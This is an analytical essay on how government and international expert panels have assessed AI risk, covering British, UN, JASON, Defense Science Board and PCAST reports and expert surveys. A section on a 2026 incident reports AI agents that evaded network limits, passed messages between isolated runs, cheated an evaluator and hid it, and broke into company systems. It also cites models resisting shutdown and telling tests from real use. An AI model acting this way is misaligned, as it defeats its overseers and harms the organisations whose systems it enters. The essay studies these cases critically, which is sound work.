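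Loss of control was one of eight kinds of future risk in the paper. On existential risk, the officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat from future systems, and that many experts considered it very unlikely. The first part of that is a weak claim, since nobody can rule out much about machines that do not exist yet. But the officials went on to ask what a disaster would require. An AI system would need some control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and it would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. They described three ways this might happen:

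- A system that can improve itself pursues its goal in a harmful way and avoids correction or shutdown.
- One company's technology ends up running several essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer manage without systems they do not understand.

The last two do not require an AI system to turn against people. The officials also named abilities that would raise the risk, such as evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems and behaving differently in training than in use. This list was more useful than their conclusion because evaluators can look for each ability. However, there were no agreed tests for these abilities at the time.

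The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warns that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit and might have missed evidence. The office says the scenarios were still in regular demand across government. In 2026 it replaced them with five new ones in *AI Scenarios 2030*: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

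### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the synthesis that came out of Bletchley, is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version appeared in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, and the second edition was announced on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, 2026).

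Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI report can therefore include findings that a government dislikes, but nominating an adviser does not commit a government to those findings. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* points out.

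The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found that new models could produce step-by-step guides to making pathogens and toxins that went beyond PhD-level expertise, but said it was unclear whether novices could use them. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report noted a change since the interim version because OpenAI now had a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The October 2025 update added that companies had released new models with extra safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons.

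Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites the 2026 edition's finding that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. This figure does not measure the chance of an attack, which would also require materials, a laboratory and practical skill. The 2025 question about novices remained largely open.

Evidence on cyber attacks was easier to collect because researchers can test AI agents in cybersecurity competitions, whereas they cannot safely let a novice try to make a dangerous pathogen. The 2025 report raised concerns about autonomous programs that could find weaknesses in open-source software. The 2026 report, as Fattahi notes, said that AI agents had reached the top 5 per cent in such competitions, though these are easier than attacking a well-defended network.

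### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reported that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. According to Minkara, they serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029.

The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel has no such power, since it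 can only describe evidence, not prescribe policy.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries in its preliminary report, with no more than two from any country. The United States and China have two members each, which together make up 10 per cent of the panel, although the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. This spread helps the panel's standing with governments of countries that build no advanced models, but most of the people who know such models best work in the United States and China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argued that a panel like this loses authority if it neglects either scientific credibility or political legitimacy.

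The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, with a comprehensive one due in 2027. The preliminary report covers health, farming, jobs, languages and human rights as well as danger. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that the gap between AI's abilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The resolution that created the panel limits it to non-military matters, so it cannot study autonomous weapons, which most of the American bodies focused on.

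The panel cited two studies of AI's effect on jobs that had different results. One found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others. The other, a Danish study, found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Reporting both was useful, since an advocate might have picked one. However, the panel treated the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap may come from whom the researchers studied.

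Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, praising the report as independent science "drawn from every region". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, was much more critical. He compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, and argued that the panel had moved the people who design and train AI systems out of view. His objection is fair to the definition, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", but less so to the whole report, in which the panel also wrote that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. A legislator who copied only the definition would leave out the companies' role.

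The panel's independence also came into question in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs on urgent subjects. It released the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief summarizes what AI agents did between May and July, with no person directing the individual steps, while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of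 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more worried that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. People stopped these agents, but that does not show that they could stop more capable ones.

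Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, rejected this reading. They argued that the agents' harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI's conduct, not a malfunction, because the company had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. In their view, the panel had treated a company's negligence as a technical puzzle, when ordinary legal liability would be reason enough to act. They also objected to phrases that attribute motives to software, such as the panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

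The panel had anticipated some of this. It wrote that words like "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour resulting from deliberate corporate choices. It also discussed liability, but thought courts would struggle to establish causes and decide what counts as reasonable care.

The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be negligent by running agents whose goals it has not managed to set, but they lead to different remedies. If weak security was the whole problem, better isolation and the threat of lawsuits should mostly solve it. If training itself produces agents that look for ways around their limits, isolation will work only until an agent is capable enough to defeat it. One incident cannot settle which is true, and Tucker and colleagues are right that the agents' written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why they acted.

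### How the wording on loss of control changed

The British paper, each edition of the international report that followed it, and the later UN documents all cover the same subject, so readers can see how the language changed.

- In October 2023, the Government Office for Science could not rule out an existential threat. It noted that autonomous agents such as AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop.
- In January 2025, Bengio's writers listed loss of control of future systems among the main risks, according to Cliffipedia's *International AI Safety Report*. They found that experts' opinions ranged from implausible to likely. Bengio commented that an AI that could not plan far ahead was hardly going to escape human control.
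- In February 2026, he named autonomous agents as the main change since the first edition. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records his concern that they could now work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, all with less human oversight. The second edition's writers also found that models were learning to tell safety tests from real use.
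- In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- In September 2026, the panel described a real case.

The reassurance given in 2025 depended on AI lacking a certain ability. Agents gained much of that ability within about a year, and the wording changed accordingly. In its September brief, the panel still gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and wrote that no reliable estimate existed.

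Agreement among these documents is also weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. Bengio led or co-led the groups that wrote the last four, and the UN panel repeatedly cited his international report, including for its account of how companies control safety evidence.

### The National Academies' rapid consultation

The US National Academies, whose committee wrote the ALPAC report in 1966, now also use rapid expert consultations. In these, a small group summarizes what existing research can support on an urgent question, without the long deliberation of a full consensus study. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes a 2026 consultation on AI and cybersecurity. The consultation's main conclusion was that AI would increase cybersecurity risks in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run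 with enough investment and coordination.

The academies had reached a similarly two-sided conclusion about biotechnology in 2025, finding that AI tools could improve American biosecurity but that the country would need monitoring and safeguards against misuse. Conclusions like these are hard to prove wrong, because the good outcome depends on what governments do. The cybersecurity finding is still useful because it describes the order of events. If attackers benefit before defenders do, a government that waits to see the outcome will not have acted during the most dangerous period.

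### Consensus, delay and evidence held by companies

Critics of expert consensus worry that a large group will agree only on mild statements, and the evidence from the UN panel is mixed. Bengio said in July that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The 40 members' executive summary made a narrower claim, that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would not violate instructions. But the panel also used the phrase "catastrophic outcomes", which is not mild, and in October Tucker and colleagues accused it of giving too much weight to abstract risks of losing control.

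The panel says that its report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. This lets the members publish without unanimity, but readers do not learn who disagreed or about what. For example, the panel wrote in its brief that some experts thought human extinction plausible and others thought it highly unlikely, but readers could not tell whether the experts were evenly divided.

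Delay is a more serious weakness. The panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become 3.3 to eight times longer in a year, so a year-old synthesis describes AI systems much weaker than the current ones. The panel also reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. It cited a research survey from 2024 for its statement that AI models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown.

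Both groups have responded by publishing more often. Bengio's team published two updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel released its brief about two months after the incident it described. Faster publication has meant less checking, and the panel labelled its brief an "advance unedited version".

Companies hold much of the evidence, and neither group can solve that problem by publishing reports. British officials noted in 2023 that developers knew more than anyone else about their next models. In 2026 the UN panel found that government experts mostly saw only the test data that companies chose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

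For example, the panel's own discussion of cyber attacks relied mainly on information from Anthropic and from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had used an Anthropic model to look for flaws. Mozilla's monthly security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel called this a 1,000 per cent increase, but those figures imply at least 1,300 per cent. Outsiders cannot easily check how many of the flaws were serious or how much of the work the model did by itself.

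The panel proposed independent testing to a common standard, as regulators require for medicines and aircraft, and deeper access to models for trusted evaluators. For its brief, it was able to compare the two companies' disclosures with an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Until governments require such access, reviews of published research will mainly cover what companies choose to publish.

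## How the sponsor and the question shaped the answer

Between November 2014 and January 2017, four groups studied much the same technology for different offices in Washington and London. The Defense Science Board (DSB) examined autonomy, JASON examined AI and AGI, White House officials prepared a report on the future of AI, and Britain's chief scientific adviser wrote a paper for policymakers. White House officials published a request for public comments on 27 June 2016, the day JASON heard its first briefings. None of the four recommended urgent action against a catastrophe caused by AI.

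The advisory groups' sponsors may not have asked about catastrophe, or may have wanted a case for funding AI. Or the groups may simply have reported what most computer scientists thought.

### What each sponsor asked

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, sent the DSB a memo on 17 November 2014, soon after the department started an initiative to find new military capabilities, according to Inside Defense. The journalist Patrick Tucker (2014) quoted Kendall's questions in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*. Kendall asked what machines could not yet do autonomously, when people had to intervene, what limited the use of autonomy and how the Pentagon might overcome those limits. A defence official told Tucker, "We want a real roadmap for autonomy."

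JASON received four questions, which it described as "yes/no" questions about the state of AGI:

- Had researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way?
- Had they made enough progress on reasoning and planning to create elements of general intelligence for large, uncertain settings?
- Did they understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that users would trust, and that could represent users' goals?
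- Could people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and verify and control them?

The panel's answers were mostly negative, though it saw considerable potential in systems that represent their users' goals.

The White House report had no tasking letter. The nearest equivalent is the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which lists ten topics and invites comments on anything else. "Safety and control issues" is third on the list, and AGI does not appear. Six of the topics are about research, training, data sets and prizes.

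| Study | Sponsor | Question | AGI or catastrophe in the remit? | Time horizon | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSB, June 2016 | Under secretary of defense for acquisition | What stands in the way of wider military use of autonomy? | Neither, by name | Near term and the next two decades | Adopt autonomy faster and build trust in it |
| White House, October 2016 | The White House itself | What research does AI need, and what challenges and opportunities does it bring? | Safety and control, but not AGI by name | None in the request | Long-term fears should have little effect on current policy |
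| British paper, November 2016 | Chief scientific adviser, with the Home Office | What is AI, what are its benefits, and how should government manage ethical and legal risks? | Neither | Three to five years | Pursue the benefits and make someone accountable for decisions |
| JASON, January 2017 | Assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering | How close is AGI, and can people verify AI agents? | AGI, yes; catastrophe only through a mention of the 2015 open letter | None | AGI is not advancing quickly, so spend modestly on it |

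### Whether the remit excluded the danger

The remit explains almost everything in the British paper. The Government Office for Science was asked about ethical and legal risks over three to five years, and it answered with options such as certifying the people who create algorithms, appointing an ombudsman and setting up ethical review boards. The absence of AGI from the paper is therefore no evidence of what the Office thought about it.

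Kendall's remit was less restrictive. Its two-decade horizon was long enough to consider much more capable machines, and his question about when people must intervene could have led the DSB to consider machines that people cannot stop. But he presented limits on autonomy mainly as obstacles to overcome. Tucker compared the memo with recent warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and thought the study might confirm or refute some of those fears. The official he interviewed agreed that what other countries, companies and hobbyists might do with AI was "a concern", but Kendall had not asked about it. The panel was also cautious about policy questions it did take up. Zenko noted that it discussed fully autonomous lethal weapons in offensive operations but made no specific recommendations about them.

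A narrow remit can explain why a panel left a subject out, but it cannot explain the other two conclusions, because those panels considered the subject and played it down. The questions JASON was asked were mainly about AGI, and the White House report described how superhuman machines might drive people extinct before advising that such concerns should not be the main driver of policy.

The form of JASON's questions still mattered. The first three were about the state of science in 2016, so the panel could truthfully answer "no" without forecasting anything. The fourth was about whether people could verify and control AI agents, and JASON's answer, that the methods were immature, was not reassuring. Its most reassuring passage was in the introduction, where it discussed whether AI threatened humanity's existence, although nobody had asked it to.

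### Whether the sponsors wanted a case for spending

The Defense Science Board's advice fits this suspicion best, since Kendall asked how to expand the use of autonomy and the board told him to hurry. But the board decided not to recommend major new programmes because of the budget, and proposed experiments and prototypes instead (Defense Science Board, 2016). It also put more weight on changing how the Pentagon tested and managed autonomous systems than on any single programme, which is a little surprising if the study was mainly meant to justify new spending.

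JASON's advice on AGI went against its sponsor's wishes. The sponsor had written that the Pentagon must develop the science base for AGI. David Han, who oversaw the sponsor's basic research in machine intelligence, arranged the 17 briefings. Seven of them, including his own, had general or human-level intelligence in their titles. JASON heard a good deal about AGI from people who worked on it, but advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI spending modest. It supported spending on AI in general, so the report was still useful to officials who wanted more money for the whole field.

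The White House case can't show whether a sponsor shaped the answer, because the same officials set the question and wrote the answer, with no separate sponsor to please. The administration said in its request for comments that it was already working to use AI for the public good, and its report then called for more research. The British paper made no real case for spending, and the Government Office for Science wrote that none of the paper's options for oversight was government policy.

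It is also unclear how wanting money would affect a panel's assessment. Officials who want a larger AI budget might play down the risk of catastrophe to avoid a public backlash, or emphasize it to get funding for safety research.

One national security sponsor received a very different message. The Washington Times (2017) reported on a 132-page study that Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan had written for the director of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They expected AI to become central to military power. They also called it "speculative but plausible" that superintelligent systems posed a potentially existential threat, a statement that two authors can agree on more easily than a committee can.

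### Whether the panels reported the majority view

Surveys from 2016 make it possible to compare the panels with AI researchers, though the answers depend heavily on the question.

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question poll sent to 193 fellows of the main American society of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* says he asked when they expected superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it. About 80 replied. According to Mike Brown of the website Inverse, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years and 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years. The remaining quarter answered "never".

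These replies support the White House forecast that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years, but less strongly than they seem to, because they concern superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds. One could expect a machine as capable as an ordinary person to arrive sooner.

Etzioni took the result as a sign that experts were not worried. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked about danger. Bostrom had asked about it in an earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines ordinary harm with existential catastrophe, so it does not show how many of them feared extinction.

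A larger survey of machine learning researchers asked about both timing and danger. Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran it in 2016 with Dafoe and two others, as described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), too late for any of the four groups to use:

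- Respondents from North America put an even chance of such machines 74 years away. Respondents from Asia put it 30 years away.
- Neither seniority nor how often other researchers cited a respondent's work predicted the dates they gave.
- The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.
- On research to reduce the risks of AI, 48 per cent wanted society to give it more priority and 12 per cent wanted less.

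The panels therefore reported majority opinion fairly when they said AGI was decades away. But American panels that mostly consulted Americans would have heard later dates than they might have heard elsewhere, and choosing eminent experts would not have corrected for this. The White House report referred to a consensus of private-sector experts, yet forecasts differed by 44 years between two continents.

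JASON did not describe the field's views on danger well. It had written that most computer scientists found the claims of existential threat "at best uninformed". But machine learning researchers who give a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction do not seem to consider the worry uninformed, and four times as many respondents wanted more work on the risks as wanted less. JASON might still have been right about other computer scientists. The White House was closer to the researchers' views when it allowed the possibility "some attention" and recommended research on how to manage more capable systems.

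The surveys are also imperfect measures. Fewer than half of the fellows answered Etzioni's poll, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

### Limits of the comparison

Four studies are too few to separate the effects of the sponsor, the remit and the choice of members. The three American studies also shared people or sources. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed both the DSB and JASON, and two military researchers, Brian Sadler and Marc Steinberg, advised the DSB before briefing JASON. JASON and the White House's National Science and Technology Council cited the same Stanford panel, although the council used it for the history of AI and JASON used it as evidence about danger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a member of that panel, had already written that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred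 years". Agreement among the American reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

A sponsor can also avoid disagreement by choosing advisers who already share its views. The Pentagon appointed the DSB's members, while JASON chose its own, and only JASON advised against something its sponsor clearly wanted. This is consistent with the choice of members mattering more than later pressure on them, but it is a single case.

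Outsiders would have had trouble detecting such pressure. The Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015) shows that the under secretary who had commissioned the study also decided to close every session to the public when the DSB panel met for nearly two weeks in August 2015.

### Advice that sponsors did not want

Several reports reached conclusions their sponsors did not want, and sponsors differed in how they responded. ALPAC's pessimistic 1966 report on machine translation was easy for its sponsors to act on, because they were already losing patience with the field.

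JASON's work on nuclear warheads is a harder test of whether sponsors shape the answer, because its sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had a large programme at stake. The agency wanted to make new plutonium pits, and its strongest argument would have been that the existing pits were ageing rapidly, but JASON's full studies of 2006 and 2026 did not find this. The agency could still quote JASON's short 2019 call for new production and withhold the full 2026 report.

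Sponsors often don't need to influence their advisers, because they can ignore the advice. Congress did not double spending on AI research every year, as the National Security Commission on AI had asked it to, and it does not appear to have created the AGI programme that its China commission put at the top of its 2024 recommendations. Neither commission seems to have been penalised for its request.

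These cases are evidence against the claim that sponsors dictate conclusions. They are much weaker evidence that advisers are free of pressure, because if a panel softened its draft to please a sponsor, the published text would show little sign of it.

### The American testing centre in 2026

A government can also influence advice through the evidence advisers rely on. In the United States, much of the official evidence about the most capable AI models comes from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the testing division of the Commerce Department. Advisory bodies need the kind of test results it produces, though it is not an advisory body itself.

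On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a similar account from the news site The Information on 12 October. In that account, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The accounts differ on whether the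 arrangement was a formal move or an informal reporting line, and both rely on unnamed officials.

Kratsios's part is particularly important because he has also chaired PCAST, which is due to report on AI risk. If the account is right, he would have influence over the work of both the council and the testing centre.

The centre was in a weak position to resist pressure. According to ABC News, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was acting director. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

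Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that access to the president's staff could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither side could point to a finding that officials had changed, and outsiders cannot check for one while the centre publishes nothing.

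## Who sat on the panels and what they stood to gain

A sponsor can influence a report by choosing who sits on the panel. President Biden chose mostly university researchers for his science council, whereas President Trump later chose mostly heads of technology companies. In October 2026, a White House task force asked Trump's council for a report on the risks of AI. Some of the council's members run companies that would have to follow any new AI rules.

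### The 2026 science council

Trump named the first 13 members of PCAST on 25 March 2026. Only one, John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, was a university researcher. He had shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on quantum mechanics. Most of the positions Taylor listed for the members have some connection with the AI business.

| Field | Members | What they could gain or lose from AI policy |
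|---|---|---|
| AI models | Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Rules on testing and liability would apply to their companies directly |
| Chips | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) | Sales depend on how much computing power AI developers buy, and on export rules |
| Cloud computing and computers | Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies) | Their companies supply AI developers and government agencies |
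| Investment and start-ups | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase), David Friedberg (formerly of The Climate Corporation) | Policy can change the value of technology companies |
| Nuclear power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Data centres need a great deal of electricity |
| University research | John Martinis | Universities rely on federal research money |

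Several important AI companies had no seat on the council. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that the list of members did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI or anyone from Microsoft. Nobody from Anthropic was on the list either.

David Sacks, who co-chaired the council with Michael Kratsios, was a venture capitalist then leaving his post as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, described him as having extensive investments in both. He was still co-chair in November. R&D World, a trade magazine, noted that he and Friedberg also co-host a podcast.

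The White House had promised more appointments "in the near future", but press coverage of the council's cancelled November meeting named only people from the original list. The meeting would have been the council's first, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), so the members had gone more than seven months without meeting.

### How earlier councils differed

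Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted academic researchers in 7 of 13 council seats in Trump's first term, 19 of 28 (68 per cent) under Biden and 1 of 13 (8 per cent) in March 2026. These counts exclude the chairs. Taylor counted 8 of 15 for Trump's first term, apparently because he included everyone who had served.

The balance could still change, since the council may have up to 24 members. If Trump gave all 11 empty seats to academics, they would hold 12 of 24.

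Two-thirds of the 30 members of Biden's panel, including the co-chairs, belonged to the National Academies, whose members elect new ones for distinguished work in science, engineering or medicine. Mervis (2026) also reported in *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* that 14 of the 30 were women, compared with two of the 13 members of Trump's 2026 panel.

Academy membership is an imperfect measure of independence from industry. Brin, Huang and Su all belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Membership also measures technical knowledge imperfectly. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Laura Greene, who helped lead the 2024 study of AI in research, called Martinis and Su "outstanding".

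The change in which business people were chosen may matter as much as the drop in academics. Earlier presidents usually chose companies' chief technology officers or heads of research. In Trump's first term, five of the seven industry members held such posts and two were chief executives. A head of research is more likely to know how a system fails, but a chief executive has more power to change what the company does about it and is more directly responsible for its profits.

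These choices are hard to reconcile with the White House's first announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), which promised scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) noted that the order creating the council also required "diverse perspectives and expertise". The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fair balance of points of view.

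But a panel whose members work for different employers may still lack a balance of views. A company that sells chips may want looser export rules than one that competes with foreign AI developers, but the members' commercial interests mostly align on whether the government should regulate AI developers at all.

### Interests outside industry

Academics also stand to gain from advice about AI. Biden's council, made up mostly of academics, asked Congress to fund more computing power for researchers. The council could have made this request honestly, since scientists who lack computing power have good reason to think that science needs more of it.

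Academic and commercial interests can bias a panel's advice in different ways. A university researcher may exaggerate the value of research or of a favourite field. An executive may do the same and may also oppose a safety test that would delay a product. Council members who want a larger research budget have less reason than executives do to play down danger, and a frightening finding might even help them get the money.

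Several members of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) worked for technology companies. The commission asked for a great deal of federal spending on AI, much of which would presumably have gone to such companies.

Trump chose all of his council's members, but several people chose the NSCAI's commissioners, so no single sponsor could select a panel to suit itself. Some commissioners still had commercial interests.

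An industry background does not determine someone's later views either. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI and had earlier headed Google, later opposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, even though such a programme would have brought large federal contracts to AI and cloud companies.

### Whether membership changes the findings

The best test of whether a financial stake influences panel members would compare how members with and without one voted on the same question after hearing the same evidence. AI panels rarely allow this because they publish an agreed text rather than individual votes. Outsiders can usually compare only whole panels, which differ in much more than their membership.

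JASON's academic scientists were less keen on AGI research in 2017 than the NSCAI, which had industry members, was in 2021. Commercial interests could explain the difference, but the two reports show only an association between membership and advice. Congress had asked the NSCAI how to advance AI, the technology had improved in the meantime, and many of the commissioners' proposals had supporters without any stake in an AI company.

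Panels of very different kinds have also agreed that existing tests could not give people enough reason to trust AI systems. The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel, which drew heavily on defence companies and consultants, reached this finding, as did JASON and the NSCAI. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the finding came from any one group's interests. Industry had relatively little to lose from it, however, because the panels' main remedy was more research and better testing by the government. None of them proposed barring companies from selling a civilian product until it had passed such a test.

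A panel's members may also have less influence on the text than readers would assume from the roster. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. The members still decide what to ask for and whether to approve the result, so it is easier for them to reject a finding than to produce one.

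Some of them may have had more influence outside the council. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI that he had planned to sign that afternoon in front of several AI companies' chief executives. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The news site Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had pushed for the delay, according to The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order cites need to compete with China*. Meta, xAI and Sacks's investment firm did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

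An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Sacks "hated" the order, but gave Trump's own dislike of regulation as the main reason for the delay. If these accounts are right, two of the three people who lobbied Trump belonged to PCAST, which had not yet met. The third, Musk, was not a member, so lobbying Trump apparently did not require a seat. Trump may have appointed people to PCAST because they already had influence with him.

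### Whether companies need a seat

The main argument for including industry is that companies know things nobody else does, as both British officials and the UN's scientific panel found. A panel of outsiders could spend a year studying published research and miss a system already running in a laboratory. People who build AI systems can also tell a panel which safeguards are practical.

This argument is weaker for the 2026 council than it first appears. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were OpenAI's, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a seat on the council. The council includes people from Google and Meta, but it also includes Huang and Su, whose companies compete with each other. An executive is unlikely to describe an unreleased product in front of a rival, and the law gives the public access to many of an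 advisory committee's papers.

The objection to industry members is that they sell the product they are assessing, which could distort their advice about both its power and its safety. Claims that AI will soon be extremely powerful can attract investors, and claims that it is already safe can keep regulators away. A panel should therefore not assume that industry members will always be too optimistic about safety or too cautious in forecasting what their systems will do.

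Sunil reported that in 2026 Democrats in Congress were preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. Both subjects could fall under "model control and accountability", one of the three areas PCAST was asked to cover. If they did, Zuckerberg would be advising the president on whether Meta should face outside tests, and Huang would be advising him on rules that could affect how many chips Huang's customers buy.

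Officials can learn much of what companies know without giving them seats on a panel. JASON heard from a Google researcher in 2016 and wrote its conclusions without him. The White House task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies can withhold information in such meetings, but they can also do so as panel members. A legal duty to disclose test results would do more to prevent this than either arrangement.

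### What each discipline notices

Panels notice different dangers partly because of money, but also because members tend to look for the kinds of failure they know from their own work.

JASON, with its many physicists, mostly considered whether the science was ready and whether anyone could analyse a neural network well enough to rely on it. The Defense Science Board's engineers and retired officers paid more attention to crews and controls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by machine learning researchers, raised the concern that a system could learn to earn its reward in a way nobody intended, which both panels mostly passed over.

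These differences fit the panel members' training, but they also fit the instructions the panels were given. The Pentagon had asked the board about obstacles to using autonomous machines, so any panel would probably have said a good deal about crews and controls.

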